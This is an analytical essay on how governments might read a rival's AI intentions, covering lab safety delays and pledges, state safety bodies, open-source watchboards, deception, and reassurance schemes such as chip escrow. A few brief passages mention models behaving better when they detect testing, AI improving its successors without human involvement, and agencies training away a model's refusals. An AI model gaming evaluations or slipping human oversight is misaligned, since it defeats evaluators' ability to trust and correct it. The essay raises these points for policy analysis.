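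Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. A hundred people would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These security measures protect the company's own property, so it would have funded much of this work out of self-interest.

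Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. The aim is to keep AI from improving its successors without human involvement.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei explains that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time.

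A delay in training also means losing more progress when models are improving faster. The research nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If METR is right, losing six weeks of training now means losing about as much progress on such tasks as losing twelve weeks would have in 2025. But the risks that safety staff must keep up with may be growing faster too, so a larger safety team might still be falling behind.

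Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day because a stock index was adding the company. A delay isn't much of a sacrifice if it makes the company more valuable.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies. METR's estimate is an outside judgment, but it relied on data that Anthropic chose to provide. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

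The same post mentions a reason to believe the company. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on October 26, that it had chosen to delay a new model for more than a month. A company that lies in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties, so the claim is more credible there than in an essay. Anthropic therefore probably did delay the model, but the prospectus does not establish how much of the reason was safety.

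### How long pledges last

A pledge about future effort is weaker evidence than effort a lab has already made, as OpenAI's best-known safety promise shows. In July 2023 the company pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team responsible had resigned. One, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and *Fortune* reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the promised share.

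Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company grew. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not to whatever it acquired later. If a lab's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the original amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years.

Anthropic's main promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already made a similar exception. Rodriguez notes that its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system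 without comparable safeguards.

Both exceptions make commercial sense, since a lab that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But they weaken the promises in a close race, when rival governments would most want to rely on them.

Anthropic weakened its promise in February, then delayed a model in November without being forced to. OpenAI made a large promise in 2023 and apparently didn't keep it. Neither company's written commitments were a good guide to what it did next. An analyst would do better to record what labs have given up for safety, and to treat a new pledge as a forecast from an interested party. Rosenstock makes a similar point about ethics statements, which cannot signal ethical intent unless they reliably accompany ethical behavior.

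### A careful company and its government

Even a large, proven sacrifice by a company may reveal little about the state it operates in. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favorable regulation (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

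Anthropic's delay therefore can't be evidence that Washington wanted one. It may be slight evidence that Washington tolerates delays, because a government set on dominance might have ordered the labs to keep training. Suppose a leading lab would manage a delay like this in 30% of cases where the government seeks security and 25% of cases where it seeks dominance. An analyst who starts out 50% confident that the government seeks security should then move only to about 55%.

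A delay in China would be hard to interpret for a different reason. Outsiders might not know whether the state had privately asked for it, permitted it or failed to notice it.

Rival governments may not distinguish a company from its state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, they repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Readers who think this way might give Washington credit for Anthropic's caution, but they would also hold it responsible for everything else Anthropic's chief executive writes.

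A sincere proposal to slow down can also serve a state that wants to stay ahead, so parts of it would not reassure that state's rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the delay, argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and recommends keeping export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less worth stealing. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American control of the technology.

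### Evidence from the state itself

Money that a legislature sets aside for safety is better evidence about a government than anything a company does, because lawmakers could have spent it on something else. The sums so far are small. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since reported a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests models by agreement with the labs and can't block a release. Britain also gives up little by funding these tests, because most of the labs whose models it examines are American.

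The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which also relies on voluntary agreements. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers in passing to "CAISI's $10 million", the same amount that Congress allowed for the center's predecessor in 2024. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 million would pay for about a quarter of a megawatt of data center. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a small budget doesn't prove indifference, but this sum is too small for a rival to see it as a sacrifice.

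China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research institutes that formed in early 2025, partly to represent the country in talks abroad. It has no known power over the labs, but the Cyberspace Administration of China does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass its security assessment and register their models before offering certain AI services to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so the requirement does not show restraint toward other countries. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not stop a secret training run.

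In the United States, the NSA director has a role in selecting models for voluntary testing, which gives a rival another reason to doubt safety budgets. The money could go to a body that only tests models or to one that might also use them for hacking.

Binding limits and a power to stop a training run would reveal more about a state's aims than budgets do. The White House Accord provides neither because it is voluntary. Mathur reports that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency shutdown power. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would depend on one official at the Commerce Department, with no role for CAISI. If that official didn't want to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would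 permanently prevent the states from stepping in.

Few governments could slow their whole industry today even if they wanted to. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. They argued that competition discourages both companies and countries from slowing down alone (letter reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). If most security-seeking states also lack these tools, lacking them is weak evidence that a state wants to dominate.

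When a state adopts such controls, the analyst should check whether they cover the state's own projects. A civilian regulator that could stop every private lab but not the army would protect the public from corporate accidents, and might even remove a military program's domestic rivals. If 50% of security-seeking states and 45% of dominance-seeking ones would create such a regulator, its creation should raise an analyst's confidence that the state seeks security from 50% to 53%. If the regulator could also stop military training runs, and 30% of security-seeking states but only 10% of dominance-seeking ones would accept that, its creation should raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to 75%.

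## How observers gather these indicators and misread them

Much of the evidence about a rival's AI program is public, but it is scattered across company filings, budgets, local newspapers and research journals, often in a language the analyst can't read. Someone has to collect it and decide in advance what to look for. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET built a prototype system to do this for Chinese AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls it a watchboard, a system that alerts analysts when signs on a prepared list appear.

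### How the watchboard works

The team began with about 30 Chinese organizations that seemed to be working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can handle unfamiliar problems on its own. They added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes that model AI on the brain, and people who had published relevant papers in Chinese journals. After removing errors and variant spellings, they put the names into a database that shows each person's employer and coauthors.

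They then wrote three lists. The first has 31 general signs of progress, such as larger budgets and new buildings. The second covers lines of research that could lead to general AI or make it dangerous. The third contains search terms in Chinese and English, and the team wanted to keep their number between 100 and 200.

Software periodically searches for these terms in the project's own database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and in news and other web pages. A match produces an alert, and a person decides whether it matters. To run the system permanently, Hannas and his colleagues asked for a staff of about 11, more than half of them able to read Chinese. They say China has watched foreign technology through open sources since 1958 and employs 100,000 people to do it.

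A watchboard can detect only what its designers thought to look for. The 2022 search terms include "brain transplant" and "consciousness uploading" but not "large language model". Less than three years later, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a large language model.

### Aims and capability on the list

The team wanted to know who in China was taking which steps toward general AI, not what China would do with it. They thought China was no more likely than half a dozen other states to want to harm the United States with advanced AI. Most of their 31 general signs therefore concern capability, including faster chips, better algorithms and the recruitment of foreign specialists. About eight could also be evidence of aims.

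| Sign on the list | What it might reveal about aims | Why it is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of intent | What leaders want from AI | Many speeches are for a domestic audience |
| Statements about an "AI arms race" | Whether officials expect a conflict | Frightened states make them too |
| Discussion of a "singleton", a world under one decision-maker | Interest in dominance | Scholars also discuss it as a danger |
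| Secret programs | Work the state wants to hide | Every army has some |
| Researchers or research topics that disappear | A move into secret work | People change jobs, and companies protect products |
| Suspicious purchases by the police and security ministries | Plans for surveillance | They mostly concern control at home |
| Research at universities with defense ties | Military interest | Defensive armies fund research as well |
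| AI safety research | Willingness to accept delay | Any state wants models that obey |

The fifth sign alerted Flerov in 1942. Talk of a singleton comes closest to the aim that worries rivals most, but an article in a philosophy journal would trigger the same alert as a general's speech, so someone would have to read the text to tell the analyst which it was.

### Xiamen and Wuhan

Hannas and his colleagues reported one early success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, whose AGI program had vanished from an international survey in 2017. Because of that program, the team knew to look there again in 2021, and they found a new AI institute with an unusually large number of permanent or tenure-track posts. Xiamen researchers had also written 93 papers with the internet company Tencent and 46 with Huawei. The team did not find a major AGI program, but concluded that the university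 was probably returning to the subject.

In the inland city of Wuhan, the team missed a larger development despite having some of the evidence. One school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other organization in the team's data, and it still ranked second in 2020. China's main science foundation had also given two Wuhan scientists grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million for brain research. The average grant in the team's 2018 figures was about $118,000, so the team excluded the two large ones as outliers. Excluding outliers is reasonable when calculating an average, but it removes the kind of anomaly that a watchboard is meant to detect. The team also missed the opening of a large AI computing center in the city in May 2021.

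Three of the researchers, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), later studied the city again in *Wuhan's AI Development*. They used government notices, newspapers, institute websites and an online map to describe the city's AI program in some detail, and located two large computing centers side by side. One serves companies and researchers, and its capacity grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The other does work for aerospace, genome sequencing and national defense.

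They also identified two state-backed AI institutes nearby and traced the careers of their leaders. The top two figures at one institute had worked for years at American universities, with grants from US defense agencies. That institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. Its developers say it will predict the effects of policies, give early warning of problems and monitor the movement of crowds. In January 2025 the national science foundation called for similar simulations in its guide for AGI research.

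This is considerably more than satellites could show, and it includes the developers' stated purpose, which is to make industry more productive and to supervise the city's residents. Because that purpose is domestic, a foreign government can learn little from it about whether China would coerce its neighbors. The supercomputing center's defense work is also weak evidence, since provincial officials advertise it alongside gene sequencing.

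Open sources also overrepresent what people want to publicize. Wuhan's officials had good reason to boast that the city had more than 1,000 companies using AI, and an analyst who relied on their claims might overestimate the city's importance. The study describes a model trained there as China's premier system for handling text, images and sound together, but private companies in other cities have led Chinese AI in recent years. These sources would omit any secret work in Wuhan.

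### Four problems for deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, a plan for states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, assumes that they would notice the bid in time. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

His first objection is that chips, computing power and data centers are poor guides to progress. A better algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much, and none of these can be seen from above. DeepSeek's R1 needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

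Another difficulty is that a lab might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's spies could confirm what had happened. The problem is most serious if AI could become superintelligent within days, a possibility that Arnold takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the change took many months, intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding out in time.

Development is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and observers would need to watch them all. The number of labs matters less while the largest training runs need enormous data centers, which satellites can find. It would matter a great deal if training no longer needed them.

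Finally, spying can cause the crisis it is meant to prevent. A spy who can measure a lab's progress can probably also steal its work, so the lab's government may treat the spying as an attack. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to make its program look weaker than it is, unlike Khrushchev, who boasted of missiles he did not have.

All four problems concern how far a rival has got, so solving them would not reveal its aims.

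### False alarms and misses

Arnold gives an example of each error an observer could make. In a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In a miss, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese lab has adopted a powerful new model design.

A false alarm could lead to a needless attack and then retaliation, while missing a real threat could let a rival gain an advantage that nobody can later reverse. A government that thinks the second outcome is much worse will act even on evidence that is probably wrong.

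Suppose a government will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of being dominated. It initially puts the chance that its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough at 5%. Its warning system detects 90% of real breakthroughs, but also raises an alarm in 20% of cases without one. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a real breakthrough to only 19%. If the government assumes that any rival with a breakthrough would use it to dominate others, that is still above its 10% threshold, so it attacks, even though about four out of five such alarms are false.

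If the government thinks there is only a 50% chance that its rival seeks dominance, the danger falls to just under 10% and the government waits. Evidence about aims can therefore prevent a war even when the evidence about capability is poor. Fewer false alarms would also help. If the warning system raised them in 5% of cases instead of 20%, a government that attacked on every alarm would make about 5 needless attacks in 100 such situations instead of 19.

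Observers can sometimes recognize a false alarm because they know what a real threat would look like. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody has a similarly clear expectation of how a bid for AI dominance would begin.

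A government also has choices other than attacking or doing nothing. It can tighten security at its own labs, gather more evidence or ask its rival for an explanation. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false, so they are easier to justify on weak evidence.

### What observers choose to believe

Two people with the same reports may pay attention to different parts of them. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how British officials judged Nazi Germany and American officials judged the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities. Leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, for instance, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would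 keep his word.

If the pattern holds for AI, an intelligence agency will focus on counting a rival's chips, while a president will focus on how friendly the rival's leader seemed in person. Either might neglect less vivid details of how the AI program is organized, such as who can refuse an order.

Observers also tend to see a rival as more united than it is. The Chinese military researchers in Xiao's (2025) study of reactions to AlphaGo equated Google DeepMind with American state power, although it is a London lab with an American parent company. Americans often make the same assumption about China, as Kot found in his study of export controls. Arnold points out that Chinese companies must assist their government when it asks. The assumption therefore has a better legal basis there, but that obligation does not mean the state directs everything a company does.

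The opposite mistake, mirror-imaging, is to assume that a rival thinks and works as the observer's own side does. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had its own watchboard and told officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, these signs included a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors give blood for free. Gordievsky also said that officers sent home alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

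In AI, mirror-imaging could lead American analysts to assume that China must reach AGI by the American route, with ever larger models and more chips. The CSET studies help correct this because they look for other routes, although the first study emphasized brain research so heavily that its search terms neglected the main route.

People also judge the same conduct differently depending on whose it is, because they usually explain their own side's actions by its circumstances and a rival's by its character. An American official may see guards and security clearances at a US lab as sensible protection from Chinese spies, but see the same measures in China as proof that it is hiding something. A Chinese official can make the same error in reverse. Even Hannas and colleagues, who acknowledge that China might consider their watchboard unfriendly, describe China's equivalent as "a siphon" for foreign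 technology.

A simple check is to apply the list to one's own country. The United States would trigger many of the watchboard's alerts. It runs classified AI projects, its labs publish less than they used to, it has very large new computing sites, and its president says that whoever wins AI wins. An American analyst who thinks these facts have innocent explanations should ask whether similar explanations could hold in China, though sometimes they won't.

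### Can the two governments ask each other?

The United States and China could settle some of these doubts by asking each other. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round of talks would take place in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

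The two sides described the agreement with different degrees of enthusiasm. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries would jointly prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the announcement did not say when the incident channel would start. The announcement also did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

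Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both leaders had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement.

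That would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting was vaguer. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer communication to keep AI under human control. Neither this account nor Bessent's remarks mentioned the round of talks due that month. Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it reveals little about their aims, because a state that keeps humans in control can still start a war of conquest.

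It is also unclear from the announced terms whether either side may ask about activity that is merely ambiguous. An AI agent that broke into a foreign bank would presumably count as an incident, but a large excavation near Beijing would not. Chinese officials might want to ask why Trump also said on November 20, according to KJZZ, that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. He may simply want the investment at home, but the policy would also keep foreign hosts from having any leverage over American computing.

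The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting missile defenses provided for a joint commission where the two sides could raise such questions. Its tasks included discussing situations "which may be considered ambiguous". The following year, American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union was building missile silos of an unfamiliar design and suspected a violation of the limits on missiles. Soviet officials told the commission that the silos were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually reached the same conclusion. The answer was useful because the Americans could check it against what they saw as construction continued. Satellites could not check a Chinese or American official's explanation of what a data center's chips were doing.

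## Which indicators are hardest to fake

A rival can check an official's answer only against what it can observe, which the official's government may have arranged. The government can hide a threatening feature of its AI program, stage a reassuring one, or show a true one that it will later reverse.

### Hiding, staging and reversing

*In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Academies review of research on human performance, calls withholding information "dissimulation" and spreading false information "simulation." It points out that people can deceive without lying.

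A state can most easily hide things that are small or happen indoors. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice an army's own fine-tuned copy of a commercial model, a classified contract or a computing cluster of a few megawatts. Sometimes they can see a site without learning its purpose, as with the tunnels at Fordow. A gigawatt data center is much harder to hide because of its power lines and cooling units. A merger of well-known labs would be hard to hide too, since hundreds of people would change employers.

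Staging works when a government can display one part of a program and keep the rest separate, as Biopreparat did by making real vaccines while hiding its weapons work. A government can stage safety budgets, published principles, foreign scientists in a showpiece lab and the release of a second-best model. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reminder that even a car's safety claims can be hard to verify. Volkswagen's software recognized official tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers who measured emissions on the road found that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A model that behaves better when it detects a test creates the same problem, even if its developer never intended it to.

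Reversal is the hardest to guard against, because the evidence is genuine when the observer sees it. In November 1958 the Soviet Union, like the United States and Britain, stopped testing nuclear weapons, and other countries could check this with seismometers and air samples. On August 30, 1961, it announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. That October it exploded the largest bomb in history, after preparations that must have taken months. Soviet leaders may have first meant to keep to the pause, and they could cite French tests in 1960 as a reason to end it, but a rival that had correctly confirmed the pause would have been surprised either way.

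A deceptive state has reason to delay the reversal. In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) analyzed resources such as double agents and sudden changes in standard procedure. Using one usually risks exposing it, so its owner may do better to save it for a more important occasion. But Axelrod (2014), applying the model to cyberattacks, noted that if the owner waits too long, the target may discover the double agent first.

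Suppose a state would gain 1 unit by reversing a reassuring feature in an ordinary year and 20 units in a crisis, and that one year in ten brings a crisis. Each year of waiting also carries a 10% chance of losing the opportunity. In an ordinary year, waiting for a crisis is worth about 9.5 units, compared with 1 unit for acting immediately, so the state keeps behaving well. An honest state would behave the same way, so observers can't tell the two apart by their conduct in ordinary years.

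A state can reverse private ownership, civilian control, open publication and rules on military use, but it cannot take back weights it has released or training time it has given up. It can, however, stop making such sacrifices.

### The five families compared

The table rates the reassuring version of each family of indicators: labs that can refuse the army, private and competing owners, open research, data centers that are exposed or abroad, and a large effort on safety. The fifth column rates how easily a peaceful state could explain the opposite, alarming version. No study has measured how hard these features are to fake. Only the rating for the visibility of large data centers is based on published error estimates, and the other ratings are judgments.

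| Family | Visibility from outside | Cost of faking | Time to reverse | Innocent explanation for the alarming version | Would faking obstruct an aggressive plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of labs | Low | Low if the state has its own copy of the weights, otherwise high | Days to months | Strong | Only if every capable lab can refuse |
| Ownership | High in the US, medium in China | Low | Weeks to months | Strong | No |
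| Secrecy and security talk | Medium | Low for a lagging lab, high for a leading one | Days for new work, never for released weights | Strong | Only if leading labs release their best models |
| Siting and protection | High for large sites (measured) | Low at home, high abroad | Days to reassign chips, years to rebuild | Strong since March 2026 | Only if much of the computing is abroad |
| Safety effort | Low | Low for budgets, high for delays | Days | Medium | Only if someone can stop military training runs |

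Control of the labs rates low on visibility because contract terms seldom become public without a dispute like Anthropic's. A state with its own copy of the weights could fake a lack of control at no loss by letting a lab refuse it in public, but a state without a copy would have to build a second lab in secret. The time to reverse is based on the Pentagon's deadlines in that dispute, which ranged from three to 180 days. The innocent explanation is strong because any army would dislike giving a supplier a veto.

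Outsiders can usually see who owns an American lab, but ownership is less informative in China, where Beijing holds golden shares and gives private instructions. An aggressive state can leave its labs in private hands and lose almost nothing, since contracts would still give it the labs' results, and competition might even improve those results. It could start issuing compulsory production orders within weeks, but merging the labs' staff and chips would probably take months. A peaceful state might also merge its labs because it fears theft.

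Observers can count research papers, but they may be late to notice missing ones, as Flerov was with American fission research. Openness is a real sacrifice only for a leading lab, because it helps rivals catch up, which would obstruct a plan to dominate them. Commercial secrecy and fear of theft explain most decisions not to publish, but they would be weaker explanations if a state also hid which subjects its labs studied.

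Data centers are the easiest of the five to observe, although Epoch AI's estimates cover their size, not how their chips are used. An owner can easily leave a site at home exposed because it can add defenses later. Iran's drone strikes also gave every owner a good reason to harden its sites. Moving half of a country's computing abroad would be a real sacrifice, and rebuilding it at home would take years. But the state could reassign chips at home from commercial tenants to the army in days.

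Safety effort is hard to see and easy to inflate, because a lab chooses what to count. A delay is harder to fake, at least if outsiders can confirm that it happened. The chief executive could end either the safety effort or the delay with one instruction. Safety effort is rated medium because a state that thinks it is behind has an innocent reason to neglect safety, while a state with a comfortable lead has less excuse. Most safety work would not hinder an aggressor, since it needs obedient models too.

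No family of indicators does well in every column, and ownership, one of the easiest to observe, is also one of the easiest to fake. The strongest indicators are specific features rather than whole families. Two that would be hard to fake are a veto held by every capable lab and a large share of computing under foreign control. No major AI power is known to have either.

### Reassurance through American institutions

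Patell and Guest propose several changes to American institutions that might together reassure a rival.

A state's simplest option is to appoint military and political leaders whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty, especially to the posts that oversee secret weapons programs. A rival might expect such people to resist an order to subjugate it. But a president can replace them, as Donald Trump replaced his defense secretary, Mark Esper, in November 2020. Patell and Guest also worry that foreigners may not be able to see an official's convictions, and that those convictions may not last once overwhelming power arrives.

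A second proposal would have developers include respect for sovereignty in their model specifications. The United States has already promised this respect in the United Nations Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government would then adopt rules for its own use of the models, requiring it to audit any removal of the specification's limits, let as few people as possible use the unrestricted versions, and change the specification only through a public process.

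An agency that holds a model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals, and a secret exception could bypass the public process. Patell and Guest therefore expect the rules to add only a minor penalty for breaking a promise. The rules might be more useful as a warning. If the government followed them, a rival would see the limits change before anyone used the unrestricted model. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" suggests that it would resist the rules even for this purpose.

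Special access programs protect the most closely held US defense secrets, and new weapons designed with AI would probably fall under them. The defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting for a program, so that only a few leaders and designated staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees learn certain details. Patell and Guest propose banning such waivers for AI-derived programs. They also propose that the Pentagon state that it would use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, and that the under secretary of defense for policy, who helps oversee special access programs, join talks with rivals.

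Officials could get around the ban by denying that a weapon was "AI-derived", a category that will be hard to define once AI helps design nearly everything. Better-informed members of Congress would reassure a rival only if that rival expected them to object.

A more serious difficulty is that a promise about AI-derived weapons may lead a rival to think such weapons are coming. Suppose a rival sees a 5% chance that the United States is close to a decisive AI weapon and a 50% chance that it would use one aggressively. The combined risk is 2.5% (5% × 50%). After the Pentagon announces the new limits, the rival lowers its estimate of American aggression to 40%. But if it thinks the announcement is six times as likely when a weapon is near as when one is not, it also raises its estimate that a weapon is near from 5% to 24%. The combined risk rises to almost 10%, even though the rival now thinks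 better of American aims.

Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the benefits probably outweigh it, because the new limits might only mean that the Pentagon expects a less powerful weapon. If the announcement were only 1.2 times as likely when a decisive weapon was near, the danger would fall slightly, to 2.4%. The government could reduce the risk further by applying the limits to all special access programs, or by adopting them long before it had anything to hide.

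The war powers proposal would make it harder for a president to attack without Congress's approval. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often started limited operations alone. By law they must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. An AI-assisted first strike, meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, might be over before the 48-hour report was due.

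A law that required consultation before any use of force would give Congress a chance to object and make it more embarrassing for a president to go ahead anyway. Its wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack carried out by autonomous systems in one afternoon could fail to meet either condition.

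A president could also act covertly. The law normally requires the president to inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no advance notice must provide an explanation "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest propose setting a deadline and requiring the president to inform more committees. They doubt that ambitious reforms would pass, and none of the three war powers bills they cite became law. Even a strict law would not protect a rival if Congress also wanted the attack.

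### Chips held abroad as a forfeit

Under chip escrow, a state would keep AI chips in a host country, which could seize or destroy them if the state tried to subjugate a rival. Patell and Guest chose chips partly because a state can keep using them while they are abroad, so the host never has to give them back. If the host instead held money and returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait for the money and then attack.

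The size of the forfeit is harder to settle. To deter an aggressive state, it would have to match the gains from domination, and few legislatures would agree to risk that much. The power-shift problem would also erode its value. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, using prized historical artifacts, which AI would not make more abundant.

The state would also need to keep sending chips abroad because growth in its computing at home would shrink the foreign share. Suppose it begins with half its computing abroad, then doubles its computing at home every year and sends no more chips out. The foreign share falls to 33% after one year, 20% after two and 11% after three. The original chips would also be aging. A rival should therefore watch the share of computing abroad, since the host could truthfully report every year that all the chips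 were still there even as that share fell.

An aggressive state might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. That assumes the host would notice, but a campaign of hacking and political interference might succeed before anyone was sure it had started.

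The host also has to be willing to act against a powerful country when necessary, but otherwise leave its chips alone. *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot deters only if it comes with the assurance "if you stop, I won't". If the host might seize the chips anyway, the state would have less reason to behave.

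An automatic penalty would depend less on the host's courage. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025. The sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. For chips, a false alarm could destroy property worth billions of dollars, so the owner would want a way to stop the penalty, and an aggressor might use it too.

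Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, which makes agreement even less likely.

### Why indicators cannot simply be multiplied

Several weak indicators may be convincing together. Under Bayes's theorem, an analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios only if, among states with the same aims, seeing one indicator makes the others neither more nor less likely.

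Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a state seeks dominance rather than security, which is odds of 1 to 4. The state's labs then stop publishing their training methods, and the state begins vetting lab staff and puts walls and guards around its data centers. Each of these three steps is twice as likely if the state seeks dominance as if it seeks security. If the steps are independent, all three together are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, times as likely. The odds become 8 to 4, and the probability that the state seeks dominance rises to 67%.

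But the government may have taken all three steps to carry out one decision, to protect model weights from theft. If so, once the analyst has seen the first step, the other two add no evidence. The ratio stays at 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability rises only to 33%.

Real cases will usually lie between these extremes. For each new observation, the analyst should estimate how much more likely it is under one aim than the other, given everything already seen. If the vetting and the walls each have a ratio of 1.2 once publication has stopped, the combined ratio is 2.88 and the probability is 42%.

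The analyst can next look for evidence that fear of theft would not explain. Suppose the army also cancels the data centers' commercial contracts and takes all their chips. If a dominance-seeking state is twice as likely to do this as another state, even when both are guarding against theft, the probability that the state seeks dominance rises from 33% to 50%. The analyst would learn more from this than from finding more locks and guards.

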